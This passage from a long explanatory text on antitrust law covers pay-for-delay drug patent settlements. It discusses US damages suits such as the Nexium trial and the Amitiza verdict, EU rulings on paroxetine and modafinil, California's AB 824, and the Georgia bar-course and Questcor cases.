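Wholesalers, pharmacies and insurers who want damages must also prove that the illegal payment caused them a loss, which lawyers call antitrust injury, and put a figure on it. The usual measure is the overcharge, which is the difference between the price buyers paid and the price they would have paid with a generic on the market, multiplied by the amount they bought. To calculate it, they need a date on which the generic would have arrived. The law firm Katten has said this makes private suits far more complex than the basic test in Actavis.

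Buyers can try to establish the date in several ways:

- **An earlier settlement.** Without the payment, the companies would have agreed on an earlier date. Buyers need evidence that both would have accepted it and that the generic could have launched then.
- **A launch at risk.** The generic would have started selling before the patent suit ended. Buyers need evidence that it had FDA approval, a product ready and the nerve to risk ruinous damages, and that no court would have stopped it.
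- **A win in the patent suit.** The generic would have defeated the patent and launched afterwards. Buyers then have to try the patent case that the companies settled.

The choice matters most when the patent is fairly strong. In the earlier example, the patent has ten years left and a 60% chance of surviving, and the companies settle with a payment and generic entry at year 10. A civil plaintiff normally has to show that its account is more likely than not. Buyers who claim that the generic would have won in court therefore fail, because it had only a 40% chance. The same buyers, with the same harm from the settlement, can claim four years of overcharges if they instead prove that the companies would have settled on entry at year 6 without the payment.

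### How buyers lost over Nexium, Wellbutrin and HIV drugs

The first jury to hear a drug settlement case after *Actavis* found that the companies had broken the law but awarded no damages. The case concerned Nexium, AstraZeneca's heartburn medicine, which brought in at least $3 billion a year in the United States. The First Circuit's *In re Nexium (Esomeprazole) Antitrust Litigation* (2016) recounts the trial.

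Ranbaxy filed the first generic application in 2005 and settled in April 2008, agreeing not to sell its generic until May 27, 2014. AstraZeneca promised not to sell its own generic during Ranbaxy's 180 days of exclusivity. It also hired Ranbaxy to make some of its Nexium and to distribute generic versions of two other drugs. The buyers' lawyer told the jury that the payment was worth about $690 million to Ranbaxy, or $300 million according to one witness, and would cost AstraZeneca about $500 million in lost sales.

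In February 2009 the FDA stopped reviewing applications that relied on data from Ranbaxy's plant at Paonta Sahib in India, including the Nexium application, because of quality problems at the plant. Ranbaxy took more than two and a half years to prepare a request to make the drug elsewhere, and it still had no final approval when its agreed launch date arrived. The FDA eventually declared Ranbaxy's exclusivity forfeited, and Teva launched the first generic in February 2015.

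The buyers told the jury that AstraZeneca would have given Ranbaxy an earlier entry date if it had paid nothing. They said Ranbaxy could then have brought in Teva as a partner, or Teva could have got the same early date. The buyers chose not to argue that Teva would have won its patent suit, and the judge later found too little evidence for that argument.

The jury found that AstraZeneca had market power, that the payment was large and unjustified, and that the settlement did more harm than good. But it did not accept that AstraZeneca would otherwise have agreed to a launch before May 27, 2014, so the buyers received no damages. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Judgment for Drug Companies Unlikely the End of the Road*, the trial judge also refused an injunction because the buyers had not proved causation.

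A jury could not determine from the size of the payment when a generic would have reached pharmacies. If generic entry put $3 billion a year at stake and AstraZeneca gave up $500 million, the formula for minimum delay gives about two months. That suggests the payment bought some delay by AstraZeneca's own estimate.

The jury never heard some of the buyers' best evidence on when a generic would have entered without the payment. The economist Thomas McGuire had estimated the date from the stock market's reaction to the settlement, but the judge excluded the study because he thought it did not fit the case as it then stood. Another economist, Keith Leffler, would have testified that entry in February 2012 without a payment would have suited both companies, but the buyers offered his testimony too late. The witness who did testify about dates made a poor impression on the judge.

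The judge admitted on the seventeenth day of trial that he had misunderstood the buyers' theory. He had ruled that Ranbaxy's settlement could not make the companies liable, overlooking how a payment to Ranbaxy, the first challenger, could hold back Teva. The buyers still opposed a mistrial, and the First Circuit held that the verdict made any earlier error harmless.

In a private case, a court judges whether the settlement was illegal as of the day it was signed. But buyers lose money only if a generic would otherwise have arrived sooner, so later events can defeat their claim. For example, the FDA stopped reviewing applications from Ranbaxy's Indian plant ten months after the settlement was signed, which could have delayed the generic even without the settlement.

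Buyers of the antidepressant Wellbutrin XL lost their case because of another company's patent. The Third Circuit accepted in 2017 that the $233 million paid to three generic makers was large, as Costa noted. The buyers argued that one of those makers, Anchen, would have launched at risk if it had not settled. But another company, Andrx, was suing Anchen for infringing its patent. The buyers could not show that Anchen would have beaten that patent or obtained a license, so they could not prove that the settlement had kept Anchen's generic off the market.

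In most industries, buyers would not have to prove that a competitor's product was legal before complaining that someone had paid to keep it off the market. Requiring that proof is hard to avoid with drug patents, because a court cannot compensate buyers for losing the chance to buy an infringing product. But the requirement brings back the patent trial that Breyer hoped to avoid.

In 2023 a federal jury in California found for Gilead and Teva in a pay-for-delay case over the HIV drugs Truvada and Atripla. Three pay-for-delay cases went to jury trial between the *Actavis* decision and May 2026, and the plaintiffs lost all of them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Takeda Antitrust Verdict Seen as Big Win in Generic-Drug Fight* (2026).

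### The Amitiza verdict

The plaintiffs' losing streak ended on May 18, 2026, when a jury in Boston ordered the Japanese drugmaker Takeda to pay about $885 million. The case concerned Amitiza, a constipation treatment that the FDA approved in 2006 and that Takeda sold with its partner, Sucampo Pharmaceuticals.

Par Pharmaceutical was the first company to apply to sell a generic. Takeda sued it in February 2013, and they settled in late 2014. Par agreed to stay out of the market until January 1, 2021, and to pay Takeda half of its gross profits from the generic after that. The royalty would fall to 15% if one more generic entered and to nothing if two or more did.

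Takeda expressly kept the right to sell its own generic. The buyers argued that the falling royalty made this right worthless because using it would have cut Takeda's income from Par. They also alleged that a company selling an authorized generic normally hands over 90% of its profits, according to A&O Shearman's *First Jury Verdict For Private Plaintiffs In Pay-For-Delay Litigation* (2026). On that comparison, Par kept $50 of every $100 in profit when it would usually have kept $10. The buyers put the total payment at about $210 million, according to Hoodline's *Boston Jury Clobbers Takeda With $885 Million Hit in Constipation Drug Fight* (2026).

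Wholesalers, insurers and pharmacy chains, including CVS and Walgreens, sued in 2021. In October 2025 Judge Myong Joun largely refused to decide the case without a trial. Bloomberg Law's *CVS, Walgreens Inch Toward Trial in Amitiza Pay-for-Delay Case* (2025) quoted his finding that a jury should decide whether there was indirect evidence of an illegal agreement.

The complaint alleged that Par would have started selling its generic by January 2016 without the payment. One of Takeda's patents had expired in 2014, and the buyers called the others weak and easy to design around, according to MedCity News. Takeda answered that its remaining patents ran until October 2027 and that the FDA had not yet approved Par's product. It argued that patients would still have had no generic in 2026 without the settlement.

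After a four-week trial, the jury found that Takeda had substantial market power, had made a large, unjustified payment, and had implicitly agreed not to sell its own generic. The jury decided that a generic would otherwise have arrived in April 2018, more than two years later than the buyers had alleged but 33 months before the agreed date. Katten noted that the buyers' experts had modeled an April 2018 launch as one of several scenarios. The experts had also testified about whether the patents were valid, so the jury heard much of the patent case.

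The award comes to about $27 million per month of delay. At that rate, a January 2016 date would have produced damages of about $1.6 billion, so the dispute over the date was worth roughly as much as the verdict before trebling.

Takeda's *Jury Verdict in AMITIZA Antitrust Litigation in US* (2026), a notice to investors, gives the exact awards. Federal law triples the damages for the wholesalers and pharmacy chains once the judge enters judgment:

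| Plaintiffs | Jury's award | After trebling |
|---|---|---|
| Wholesalers | $474.9M | $1,424.7M |
| Pharmacy chains | $346.8M | $1,040.5M |
| Insurers and other end payors | $63.2M | $63.2M, still open to change |
| Total | $884.9M | $2,528.4M |

Some news reports give a figure of $2.65 billion, which comes from tripling the insurers' share too. Takeda set aside 402.5 billion yen, or about $2.5 billion, which turned its profit for the year into a loss, according to Fierce Pharma's *Takeda takes $2.5B legal charge after pay-for-delay verdict*.

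The award is not yet enforceable. Takeda has said it will appeal, alleging errors in the evidence and the law. In June it told investors that it expected the judgment in the second half of 2026 and would ask the court to suspend it, according to ChemXplore's *Takeda revises FY2025 results after AMITIZA® antitrust verdict*. Takeda and the health plans have since fought over whether rebates and Medicare subsidies should reduce the plans' damages, Law360's *Takeda Says Rebates, Subsidies Cut $885M IBS Drug Verdict* reported. In September the court refused to decertify a class of buyers, Perlman reported in *Takeda Can't Decertify Amitiza Class After $885M Jury Loss* (2026).

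An appeals court may look closely at the date the jury chose and at the finding of an implied promise, since the contract expressly allowed Takeda to sell its own generic. If both findings are upheld, companies will find it harder to protect themselves by reserving the right to sell their own generic in a settlement that makes doing so unprofitable.

### What the FTC can still obtain

The FTC barred Impax from making similar settlements in future, but it did not fine the company, take back the $102 million or cancel Impax's agreement with Endo.

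The agency has sometimes asked for more. In its later AndroGel case, a trial judge ordered AbbVie and its partner to hand over $448 million in profits, a remedy called disgorgement, over sham patent suits. The judge had already dismissed the FTC's claim about a reverse payment. In 2020, the Third Circuit overturned the $448 million order but revived the reverse-payment claim over AbbVie's deal with Teva, as Pink Sheet's *AndroGel $448M Pay-For-Delay Disgorgement Spiked On Appeal* reported. The agency had relied on a part of the FTC Act that lets it ask a federal court for an injunction. The appeals judges reasoned that an injunction stops future conduct and does not make a company give up past profits.

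The Supreme Court took the same view for the whole country in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* in April 2021. The FTC can still order a company to stop or ask a court for an injunction, and a company that breaks a final order risks civil penalties. The FTC can also negotiate a payment in a settlement. According to Katten, the earlier pay-for-delay cases in which it sought money all ended in settlements or consent orders. Companies now have less reason to agree to pay, because the agency cannot win the money in court.

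An order of this kind does little for the people who overpaid. Impax had been selling its generic for eight years by the time the Fifth Circuit ruled. The government agency can prove a violation more easily than private plaintiffs can, but it cannot collect damages for buyers. Their compensation depends on private plaintiffs, who must also prove when the generic would have arrived.

### Thirteen years of results

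Chief Justice Roberts predicted in 2013 that trial courts would struggle with the Actavis test, and some have. The judge in the Nexium case misunderstood the buyers' theory for most of the trial, and courts have disagreed about how much a buyer must know about a side deal before filing suit. But the FTC proved its case against Impax without litigating the patents, as the Actavis majority had said it could. Roberts also warned that antitrust trials would turn into patent trials. That has proved more accurate in private suits, because buyers who must prove when a generic would have entered without the deal often have to litigate the patent.

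Plaintiffs have won only one of four jury trials, but that record overstates how hard these cases are to prove. Most cases end in a settlement or a dismissal, and companies facing strong evidence have good reason to settle, so the few cases that reach a jury tend to be the doubtful ones. In Nexium, Teva and Dr. Reddy's both settled with the buyers before the verdict.

The delays in resolving these cases are harder to excuse. The Opana ER settlement was signed in 2010, but the appeals court did not rule until 2021. Takeda signed its agreement with Par in 2014, and the judge had still not entered judgment when Takeda reported to investors in June 2026. A brand-name drug maker can collect monopoly profits for years before it is held liable, though trebled damages may make up for this if buyers eventually win.

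The threat of a lawsuit therefore matters more than the few decided cases. Costa pointed out that the FTC challenged only 6 of the 1,336 settlements between brands and generics in the first fifteen years of this century. Yet large cash payments became rare after Actavis, and most companies went on settling without a payment. On this evidence, the test deters obvious payments reasonably well.

Antitrust review of these payments works less well once companies learn to disguise them. Sharon Robertson, a lawyer who represents buyers, told Bloomberg Law that brand-name drug makers had moved from "bags of cash" to promises not to sell their own generics, and then to subtler terms. Plaintiffs must prove that each new kind of term is a payment. This also leaves honest companies unsure which royalties they can safely agree to, and a mistake can cost them three times the buyers' losses more than a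 decade later.

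## Stricter rules in Europe and California

Under US federal law, plaintiffs have to prove that a reverse payment harmed competition. In the European Union, an authority can find the same payment illegal without showing that it delayed a generic or raised a price. California's legislature has told courts to presume the harm.

The EU rule comes from Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits agreements whose "object or effect" is to restrict competition. To prove a restriction by effect, an authority must show the agreement's actual or probable effect on the market. A restriction by object is an agreement so harmful by nature that nobody needs to prove its effects. Price-fixing is the usual example, but the European Commission has also applied the category to an agreement among carmakers to hold back emissions-cleaning technology. The Commission itself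 investigates and fines companies, which can appeal to the General Court and then, on points of law, to the Court of Justice.

### How the EU test works

The Court of Justice set out its test for patent settlements in a case about the antidepressant paroxetine, which GSK sold in Britain as Seroxat. GSK's patent on the active ingredient expired in January 1999, but it held a newer patent on four forms of the ingredient and the process for making them. GSK sued when generic makers prepared to enter the market.

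Generics (UK), known as GUK, settled in March 2002, the day before trial. GSK agreed to buy GUK's stock of generic paroxetine for $12.5 million, pay up to £0.5 million of its legal costs and give it a "marketing allowance" of £1.65 million a year. Alpharma settled that November for £4.7 million in cash, including £3 million for the cost of preparing its launch. Both companies dropped their patent challenges and kept their own products off the market. They could sell only limited quantities of GSK-made paroxetine.

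Britain's Competition and Markets Authority fined the companies £44.99 million in 2016. A British tribunal then asked how EU law applied, and the Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Generics (UK) Ltd v Competition and Markets Authority* (2020), gave it three questions to work through:

1. Were the companies at least potential competitors? The generic must have had a firm intention to enter and the ability to do so. Applying for approval, building up stock and challenging the patent are all evidence of this. The authority need not prove that the generic would actually have entered. A patent on a manufacturing process is not an insurmountable barrier, even if a court has issued a temporary injunction.
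2. Did the generic receive a net gain? The authority adds up everything of value that the brand provided, including profits from a distribution contract. It then subtracts compensation for legal costs, fair pay for goods or services, and the value of any legitimate claim that the generic gave up. GUK, for example, gave up GSK's promise to compensate it if the temporary injunction turned out to be wrong.
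3. Can anything explain that gain except a shared interest in not competing? If nothing can, and the gain was large enough to persuade the generic to stay out, the agreement is in principle a restriction by object. The gain can be smaller than the profit the generic would have made by winning in court.

The companies can still defend the settlement by proving that it helped competition enough to raise a reasonable doubt about its harm. GSK's agreements slightly lowered the price of paroxetine, but the Court of Justice considered this benefit minimal and probably uncertain, because the generic makers had no reason to undercut GSK while the agreements capped their supplies.

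Among American tests, this one is closest to the "quick look" test that the Third Circuit adopted in the K-Dur case. The main difference is that a European authority must first rule out legitimate explanations for the payment, while the Third Circuit required only proof of a payment and a delay.

### Three later cases

The Commission began fining companies for these deals well before the paroxetine ruling. On June 19, 2013, two days after the Actavis decision, it fined the Danish company Lundbeck and several generic makers over the antidepressant citalopram. Lundbeck's original patent had expired, leaving it with weaker secondary patents. In 2002 it paid generic makers to stay out of the market and bought their supplies of the drug. The payments roughly matched the profits they could have made by entering.

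The companies lost their final appeal in 2021. According to the court's press release, *The Court of Justice dismisses the appeals of a number of manufacturers* (2021), the strength of Lundbeck's patents did not matter if the payments were large enough. The judges also held that an authority can find a restriction by object even if nobody has condemned that type of agreement before. American judges, by contrast, reserve per se rules for types of agreement they know well.

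Servier's settlements over the heart drug perindopril were harder to judge. Between 2005 and 2007, several generic makers agreed to stop challenging a Servier patent and stay off the market in return for payment. The Slovenian company Krka made a more complicated deal. According to *Case Law*, a note from the law firm Cuatrecasas, Servier gave Krka an exclusive license in seven central and eastern European countries for a 3% royalty. Krka also sold Servier two patent applications for €30 million.

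The Commission treated the Krka deal as an agreement to share markets. The General Court disagreed in 2018, though it upheld the findings about the other generic makers. In 2024 the Court of Justice restored the findings against two of Krka's three agreements and sent the third back to the General Court (press release, *The Court of Justice rules on the existence of agreements*, 2024). Krka paid the brand-name company a royalty, as generic makers usually do, but the license was worth having only because it let Krka sell in its main markets. Judge Easterbrook's reasoning about Humira would not easily cover such a deal, because AbbVie had set different entry dates for Europe and the United States, whereas Krka got an exclusive license in some countries and stayed out of others.

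The most recent case concerned side deals. Cephalon sold modafinil, a drug for sleep disorders that brought in 40% of its revenue. Its patents on the compound had expired by 2003, but others ran until 2015. Teva launched a generic in Britain in June 2005, Cephalon sued, and they settled that December. Teva agreed to stop competing until 2012 at the latest. In return, according to the law firm Macfarlanes' *Wake up call*, Cephalon paid Teva for avoided legal costs, bought modafinil's active ingredient from Teva at a premium and let Teva distribute Cephalon's products in Britain. Cephalon also gave Teva access to clinical data on another drug.

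The General Court compared these terms with what the companies would have agreed if Teva had not promised to stay out. It found that the side deals made no economic sense for Cephalon without that promise. Teva and Cephalon objected that this comparison belonged in an analysis of effects, and that it forced them to prove their innocence. The Court of Justice rejected both arguments in October 2025. It explained that the comparison was meant to show what the money was for, and that the Commission had shown that each deal had no purpose except to pay Teva. Companies may still do business with each other while they settle a lawsuit, as long as the business has a plausible explanation of its own.

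Forest would have found it harder to defend its Bystolic contracts under this approach. The American buyers lost their case before they could see Forest's internal valuations. The Commission could have obtained those documents first, then asked whether Forest would have paid the same price to a supplier that was not also agreeing to delay a generic.

| Drug and brand | Deals signed | First decision | Total fines | Court of Justice ruling |
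|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paroxetine, GSK | 2001–2002 | February 2016 | £44.99M | January 2020 |
| Citalopram, Lundbeck | 2002 | June 2013 | €145.9M | March 2021 |
| Perindopril, Servier | 2005–2007 | July 2014 | About €430M | June 2024 |
| Modafinil, Cephalon | 2005 | November 2020 | €60.5M | October 2025 |

The table shows the original fines. The Court of Justice later cut Servier's fine for its agreement with the generic maker Lupin from €37.1 million to €34.7 million.

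### The same deal under Actavis and EU law

The choice of law makes little difference when the payoff is obvious. If a brand pays $1,400 million to delay a generic from year 6 to year 10, as in the earlier example, both the FTC and the Commission should win. Outcomes are more likely to differ when the patent is strong and the payment is modest.

Suppose the same brand has a 95% chance that the court will uphold its patent. Losing the suit would cost it $600 million a year for ten years, so it would lose $300 million on average by litigating. The generic's case is worth only $50 million on average. The brand pays the generic $100 million to wait the full ten years, and $10 million of that payment covers legal costs.

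In the United States, the FTC would have to prove market power and a large, unexplained payment. The unexplained $90 million is nine times the legal costs but only 1.5% of the $6 billion at stake, so the brand could argue that a company with a strong patent would pay that much for certainty. The FTC would answer that the companies had still traded away a 5% chance of competition. Justice Breyer's reasoning supports the FTC, but a trial judge weighing the whole settlement might not agree.

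The Commission would not need to have that argument. If the generic company was ready to enter the market and challenge the patent, the two companies were potential competitors. The $90 million was nearly twice what the generic company could expect from its lawsuit, so it was enough to persuade the company to wait. The Commission could fine both companies without proving market power or any effect on prices, and they could not use the 95% as a defense.

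This makes the European test easier to apply, but it can also prohibit a settlement that helps buyers. In the case that Harris and colleagues constructed, a settlement with a large payment brought the generic to market five months sooner than the lawsuit would have on average. To prove that benefit, the companies would have to rely on the brand's 70% chance of winning. The Court of Justice considers that kind of evidence irrelevant, so they would probably lose.

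The court's treatment of patents may not apply to every drug. In all four cases, the patent on the active ingredient had expired or was no longer an obstacle, and the dispute concerned secondary patents. The judges noted that generic makers can put pressure on a brand even before the patent on its active ingredient expires, because they want to be ready to sell when it does. But a generic company that settles while a strong patent on the active ingredient has many years left could more plausibly claim that it had no real chance of entering the market.

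### California's presumption

California went further than the EU on the burden of proof. Assembly Bill 824 (AB 824), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2019, requires courts to presume that a drug patent settlement is anticompetitive if the generic company receives anything of value and agrees to limit or delay its product. Value includes an exclusive license or the brand-name company's promise not to launch an authorized generic. It excludes permission to enter before the patent expires, and the law makes some allowance for saved legal costs.

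The companies can rebut the presumption by proving that the brand paid a fair price for goods or services, or that the settlement's benefits outweigh its harm. If they fail, the penalty can reach three times the value received or $20 million, whichever is greater, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *Federal Court Limits Scope of California’s AB 824*. California's attorney general can challenge a payment of any size, whereas a plaintiff under Actavis must show that the payment is large.

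The Association for Accessible Medicines, which represents generic drug makers, sued before the law took effect in January 2020. It argued that the state was taking away negotiating tools and forcing companies into costly litigation, Courthouse News reported. In July 2020 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled that the association could not sue because it had not shown that its members faced an imminent threat of prosecution. The association refiled on the day the trial court dismissed its first case, according to the law firm Finnegan, and this time obtained a temporary injunction.

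The new suit relied on the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine courts have inferred from Congress's constitutional power to regulate commerce between the states. Under this doctrine, a state may not regulate business that takes place wholly outside its borders. Drug companies can negotiate a national settlement in New Jersey, sign it in New York and affect what Californians pay for the drug. The parties dispute whether that effect gives California the right to penalize the settlement.

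In February 2025 a federal judge in Sacramento permanently barred California from enforcing AB 824 against settlements made elsewhere, but left it in force for those "negotiated, completed, or entered into within California's borders", as the law firm White & Case reported in *Dreamin’ of entering a patent settlement agreement in California*. Companies can therefore avoid the law by negotiating and concluding their settlements outside the state.

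Both sides want the Ninth Circuit to change this result. The association has asked it to strike down the whole law. California replied in November 2025 that the dormant Commerce Clause contains no separate ban on laws that reach beyond a state's borders, according to MLex's *California AG asks US appeals court to reverse judgment* (2025). At a hearing on May 19, 2026, the state said a loss could also endanger many older laws that regulate conduct elsewhere, Atkins reported in *Calif. Urges 9th Circ. To Revive Pay-For-Delay Restrictions* (2026). Law360's case page, *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Bonta*, showed no ruling a few days after the hearing, so the 2025 injunction still limited the law to deals made in California.

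California has some support from a 2023 Supreme Court decision, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, which upheld the state's ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs even though most of the farms were elsewhere. The decision does not settle the matter, because the pork law applied to meat sold in California, while AB 824 applies to the settlement itself, wherever the companies sell the drug.

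The Washington Legal Foundation, an ally of the association, made a second argument in *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Becerra* (2020). It argued that AB 824 conflicts with federal law and frustrates the policy of Congress, which would make it invalid even for deals signed in California. The 2020 appeal ended without a ruling on that argument.

Congress could avoid the territorial problem by passing a presumption for the whole country. Chief Justice Roberts counted 11 failed bills on these settlements by 2013, and since then Senators Amy Klobuchar and Chuck Grassley have repeatedly introduced the Preserve Access to Affordable Generics and Biosimilars Act. It would let the FTC presume harm when a generic drug maker receives anything of value and agrees to hold back its product, unless the companies prove that the value was payment for something else or that the benefits outweigh the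 harm. The bill would also authorize civil penalties of up to three times the value received, which matters more now that the FTC cannot recover past profits in court.

### Would a presumption work better?

Supporters of a presumption can point to how hard it is to prove each case in full. The FTC's case against Impax took a trial with 37 witnesses, a review by the commissioners and an appeal, and private plaintiffs have won only one of four jury trials since Actavis. The companies also know why they made a payment, so it is fair to ask them to explain it. The American Antitrust Institute defended AB 824 as a natural extension of Actavis and of a California Supreme Court ruling on Cipro, and argued that the public interest does not give companies an unlimited right to settle on anticompetitive terms.

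A presumption that the settlements harmed competition would not have changed most of the losses, however. The Nexium and Wellbutrin buyers lost because they could not prove that a generic would have arrived sooner without the payment. Private buyers would still have to prove this, which is the hardest part of their case. The Bystolic buyers would have gained much more, because Forest would have had to prove that its side deals were worth the money.

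The European approach has also been slow. In the four cases, the Court of Justice ruled 17 to 20 years after the companies signed the deals. Some of that time passed before anyone opened an investigation, because drug companies in Europe did not have to file their settlements as American ones do. But the Lundbeck appeals took almost eight years, and the Servier appeals took ten without finishing the case. Two of the generic makers in Lundbeck complained that the length of the case had damaged their defense. The judges told them they should have preserved their records once the Commission began its inquiry into the industry in 2008. According to the Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *The one that almost got away* (2024), the cases before Servier were complex and slow but still a success for the authorities.

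Most companies went on settling without a reverse payment after Actavis, so there is only limited evidence for opponents' claim that a presumption would deter lawful settlements. Companies that settle on an entry date alone face little risk from AB 824 or the federal bill, but those with a real reason to trade something else are exposed. For example, a generic company that receives $2 million under a fair supply contract could face a $20 million penalty if it cannot prove the price was fair, so it may drop the contract even if the brand company needed a second supplier.

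The European test limits this risk by exempting payments too small to persuade a generic drug maker to wait. A presumption with a similar threshold would cover most of the payments that worry economists, and companies could still make small side deals without defending them in court.

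## Paying a rival to stop when there is no patent

Without a patent, the rival in the earlier example is free to sell at once. Its entry would still cost the brand $600 million a year and earn the rival $100 million, so both companies are better off if the brand pays the rival any yearly sum between those two amounts to stay out. There is also no patent expiry date to end the arrangement.

The Supreme Court dealt with a deal of this kind in 1990, in a case about courses for law graduates.

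### Two bar review companies in Georgia

Many law graduates pay for a course to prepare for the Georgia bar exam. In the late 1970s the state's two main providers were BRG, a Georgia company, and Harcourt Brace Jovanovich (HBJ), the largest provider in the country. HBJ entered the Georgia market in 1976, and the two competed directly and often intensely from 1977 to 1979.

They stopped in early 1980. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Jay Palmer et al. v. BRG Georgia* (1990), HBJ gave BRG an exclusive license to sell HBJ's materials in Georgia under the trade name Bar/Bri. HBJ promised to take no part in any business that prepared people for the Georgia exam, and BRG promised not to compete with HBJ in the other states where HBJ operated. BRG agreed to pay HBJ $100 for each student it enrolled and 40% of all revenue over $350.

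BRG immediately raised the price of its course from $150 to over $400. If the $350 threshold applied to each student's fee, HBJ received $120 of a $400 fee and BRG kept $280, nearly twice its old price.

People who had signed up for BRG's course before the 1985 exam sued. The trial judge and the Eleventh Circuit ruled for the companies. Both courts thought that price-fixing required an explicit agreement on prices, or at least a right to be consulted about them. They also thought that rivals divide a market illegally only if they split a territory where both had competed, whereas BRG had received all of Georgia.

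The Supreme Court reversed them without a full hearing. It inferred from the revenue-sharing formula and the immediate price increase that the agreement was meant to raise prices. It also held that competitors may not divide markets, whether they split one market between them or each keep a different one, and that the agreement was "unlawful on its face".

Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented because he thought deciding cases this way made mistakes more likely, though he agreed that the lower court appeared to be wrong. The Supreme Court's short opinion did not discuss whether the license needed the promises not to compete. The companies had changed their arrangement in 1982, and in *Jay Palmer v. BRG of Georgia, Inc*, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit had found no "naked agreement" to divide the market, partly because HBJ swore that it no longer competed in Georgia. That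 reasoning is circular, since HBJ had left Georgia under the agreement that the students were challenging. The Supreme Court left the effect of the 1982 changes for the lower courts to decide.

### How the bar course deal differs from AndroGel

| | Georgia bar course | AndroGel |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's position | Already selling | Had FDA approval but had not launched |
| What might lawfully keep the rival out | Nothing | A patent, if valid and infringed |
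| Dispute that the agreement ended | None | A three-year patent suit |
| Payment to the rival | $100 a student and a share of revenue | $19M to $30M a year |
| What else the payer received | Course materials and a trade name | Promotion of the drug |
| Effect on buyers | Price rose from $150 to over $400 | Depended on the strength of the patent |
| Legal test | Per se illegal | Rule of reason |

Under *Actavis*, the plaintiff must show a large payment. In the Georgia case, the justices did not ask whether HBJ's share was large, whether BRG had market power, or what a fair price for the license would have been. They relied on *United States v. Topco Associates*, a 1972 decision against companies that had simply agreed to keep to separate territories and had never competed in the same market.

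Without a patent, a promise to stay out of a market can be illegal even if the rival gets nothing for it, so two companies that each agree to hold back for free are no safer legally than two that pay. A payment is still useful evidence, because it shows that the rival gave up something of value and that the payer expected to gain from the rival's absence.

The form of the payment also gave BRG a reason to charge more, because a fee of $100 per student raised its cost of enrolling each one. Shapiro had listed high royalties per unit as one way for rivals to share a monopoly, and the Georgia formula worked much the same way. A lump sum would have given BRG less reason to raise its price, though BRG would probably have raised it anyway with its main competitor gone.

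### When a promise to stay out is lawful

Judge William Howard Taft gave the classic account of lawful promises not to compete in *United States v. Addyston Pipe & Steel Co.* (1898). Six makers of cast-iron pipe had reserved some cities for particular members of their group. For many other contracts, they held a private auction, and the member that offered the group the largest bonus won the job. The others submitted higher bids to make the contest look real. Each bonus was in effect a payment to rivals for not competing for that contract.

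The pipe makers argued that their prices were reasonable and that they had only prevented ruinous competition. Taft did not think judges could decide how much competition was enough. He would enforce a promise not to compete only if it was ancillary to a lawful contract and necessary to protect what a party got from that contract. The seller of a business, a partner leaving a firm, or an employee who learned the employer's trade could make such a promise. The pipe makers had no other contract for their promises to protect.

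The bakery seller's promise not to reopen across the street would pass this test. Judges also ask how long such a promise lasts and how much territory it covers.

Suppose HBJ had sold BRG its whole Georgia business, including its student lists and teaching contracts, and promised to stay out of Georgia for two years. That promise would have protected what BRG bought. A twenty-year promise would have lasted long after students had forgotten HBJ, and a promise to stay out of Florida would not have protected the Georgia business.

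The real agreement looks worse on this test. HBJ promised to stay out of the Georgia business altogether, even with a completely different course. It could argue that an exclusive license is worth little if the licensor sells the same course in competition with the licensee, but that argument doesn't cover a different course. BRG's promise to stay out of other states is even harder to defend. If HBJ worried that BRG would use the licensed materials elsewhere, the license could have forbidden that and left BRG free to compete with its own materials.

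If the companies show that a promise is ancillary, they avoid the per se rule, but a judge can still find the promise unreasonable after a full inquiry. The sale itself may also be illegal, because the Clayton Act forbids acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition. If one of two main providers buys the other, students have as little choice as they would under an agreement to stay out.

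### Buying the rival's project

A company can also buy the rival product before anyone launches it. The FTC accused Questcor Pharmaceuticals of doing this with the drug Synacthen Depot.

Questcor sold Acthar, a hormone treatment for infantile spasms, a rare seizure disorder in babies. Acthar was the only drug of its type on the U.S. market. According to the FTC, the price rose from $40 a vial in 2001 to more than $34,000 by 2017, and treating one infant could cost over $100,000. Doctors in Europe and Canada used Synacthen, a synthetic version that sold for a fraction of Acthar's American price.

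In June 2013 Questcor bought the U.S. rights to Synacthen from Novartis. Several other companies had also bid, and the FTC alleged that they planned to develop the drug and sell it well below Acthar's price.

The profits in the earlier example explain how a monopolist can win such an auction. A newcomer would earn $100 million a year by competing, so it will not bid more than that for each year of sales. The company already in the market would lose $600 million a year if the newcomer succeeded, so it can outbid the newcomer even if it never sells the drug it buys. Novartis only had to take the highest offer and did not need to want less competition.

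This differs from the Georgia agreement because the losing bidders promised nothing. They were free to compete, but without the rights to Synacthen they had lost an established way to do so. The case against Questcor therefore rested on monopolization, according to NAAG, the association of state attorneys general. A monopolist can commit that offense alone, so the government did not need to prove an agreement between rivals.

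Questcor claimed that it bought Synacthen to develop treatments for conditions that Acthar did not already treat. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's note *Mallinckrodt Pays $100 Million in One of FTC's Last Antitrust Actions* (2017), the FTC suggested that this was a pretext, because the drugs were so similar that Questcor could have pursued those uses with Acthar. The FTC's argument is plausible but would have needed medical evidence at trial. Its stronger allegations were that Questcor had repeatedly identified Synacthen as a threat and that other bidders had plans to get it approved. If these were true, Questcor's wish to find new uses would not explain why American patients had to go without a cheaper drug for the conditions Acthar already treated.

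The case never went to trial. In January 2017 Mallinckrodt, which had bought Questcor in 2014, agreed to pay $100 million without admitting wrongdoing, according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *Mallinckrodt and FTC Resolve Questcor Matter*. The company told reporters that it "strongly disagrees" with the allegations and that scientific data contradicted some of them, BioPharma Dive reported. The case therefore shows what the FTC was willing to challenge, but not whether a judge would have agreed.

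Mallinckrodt also had to license Synacthen to Marathon Pharmaceuticals for infantile spasms and nephrotic syndrome, a kidney disorder, and to notify the FTC before buying U.S. rights to any similar drug. The license could restore a competitor, but three and a half years had passed since the purchase and Marathon still needed FDA approval. The settlement payment equaled about 35 days of Acthar sales, by BioWorld's calculation. Since the Supreme Court's 2021 ruling, the FTC has not been able to win such a payment in court.

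### Agreeing to hold back pollution controls

Questcor's rivals had a product that someone could sell. Rivals can also agree to slow down a technology they are all working on, and each may gain from the agreement without anyone paying.

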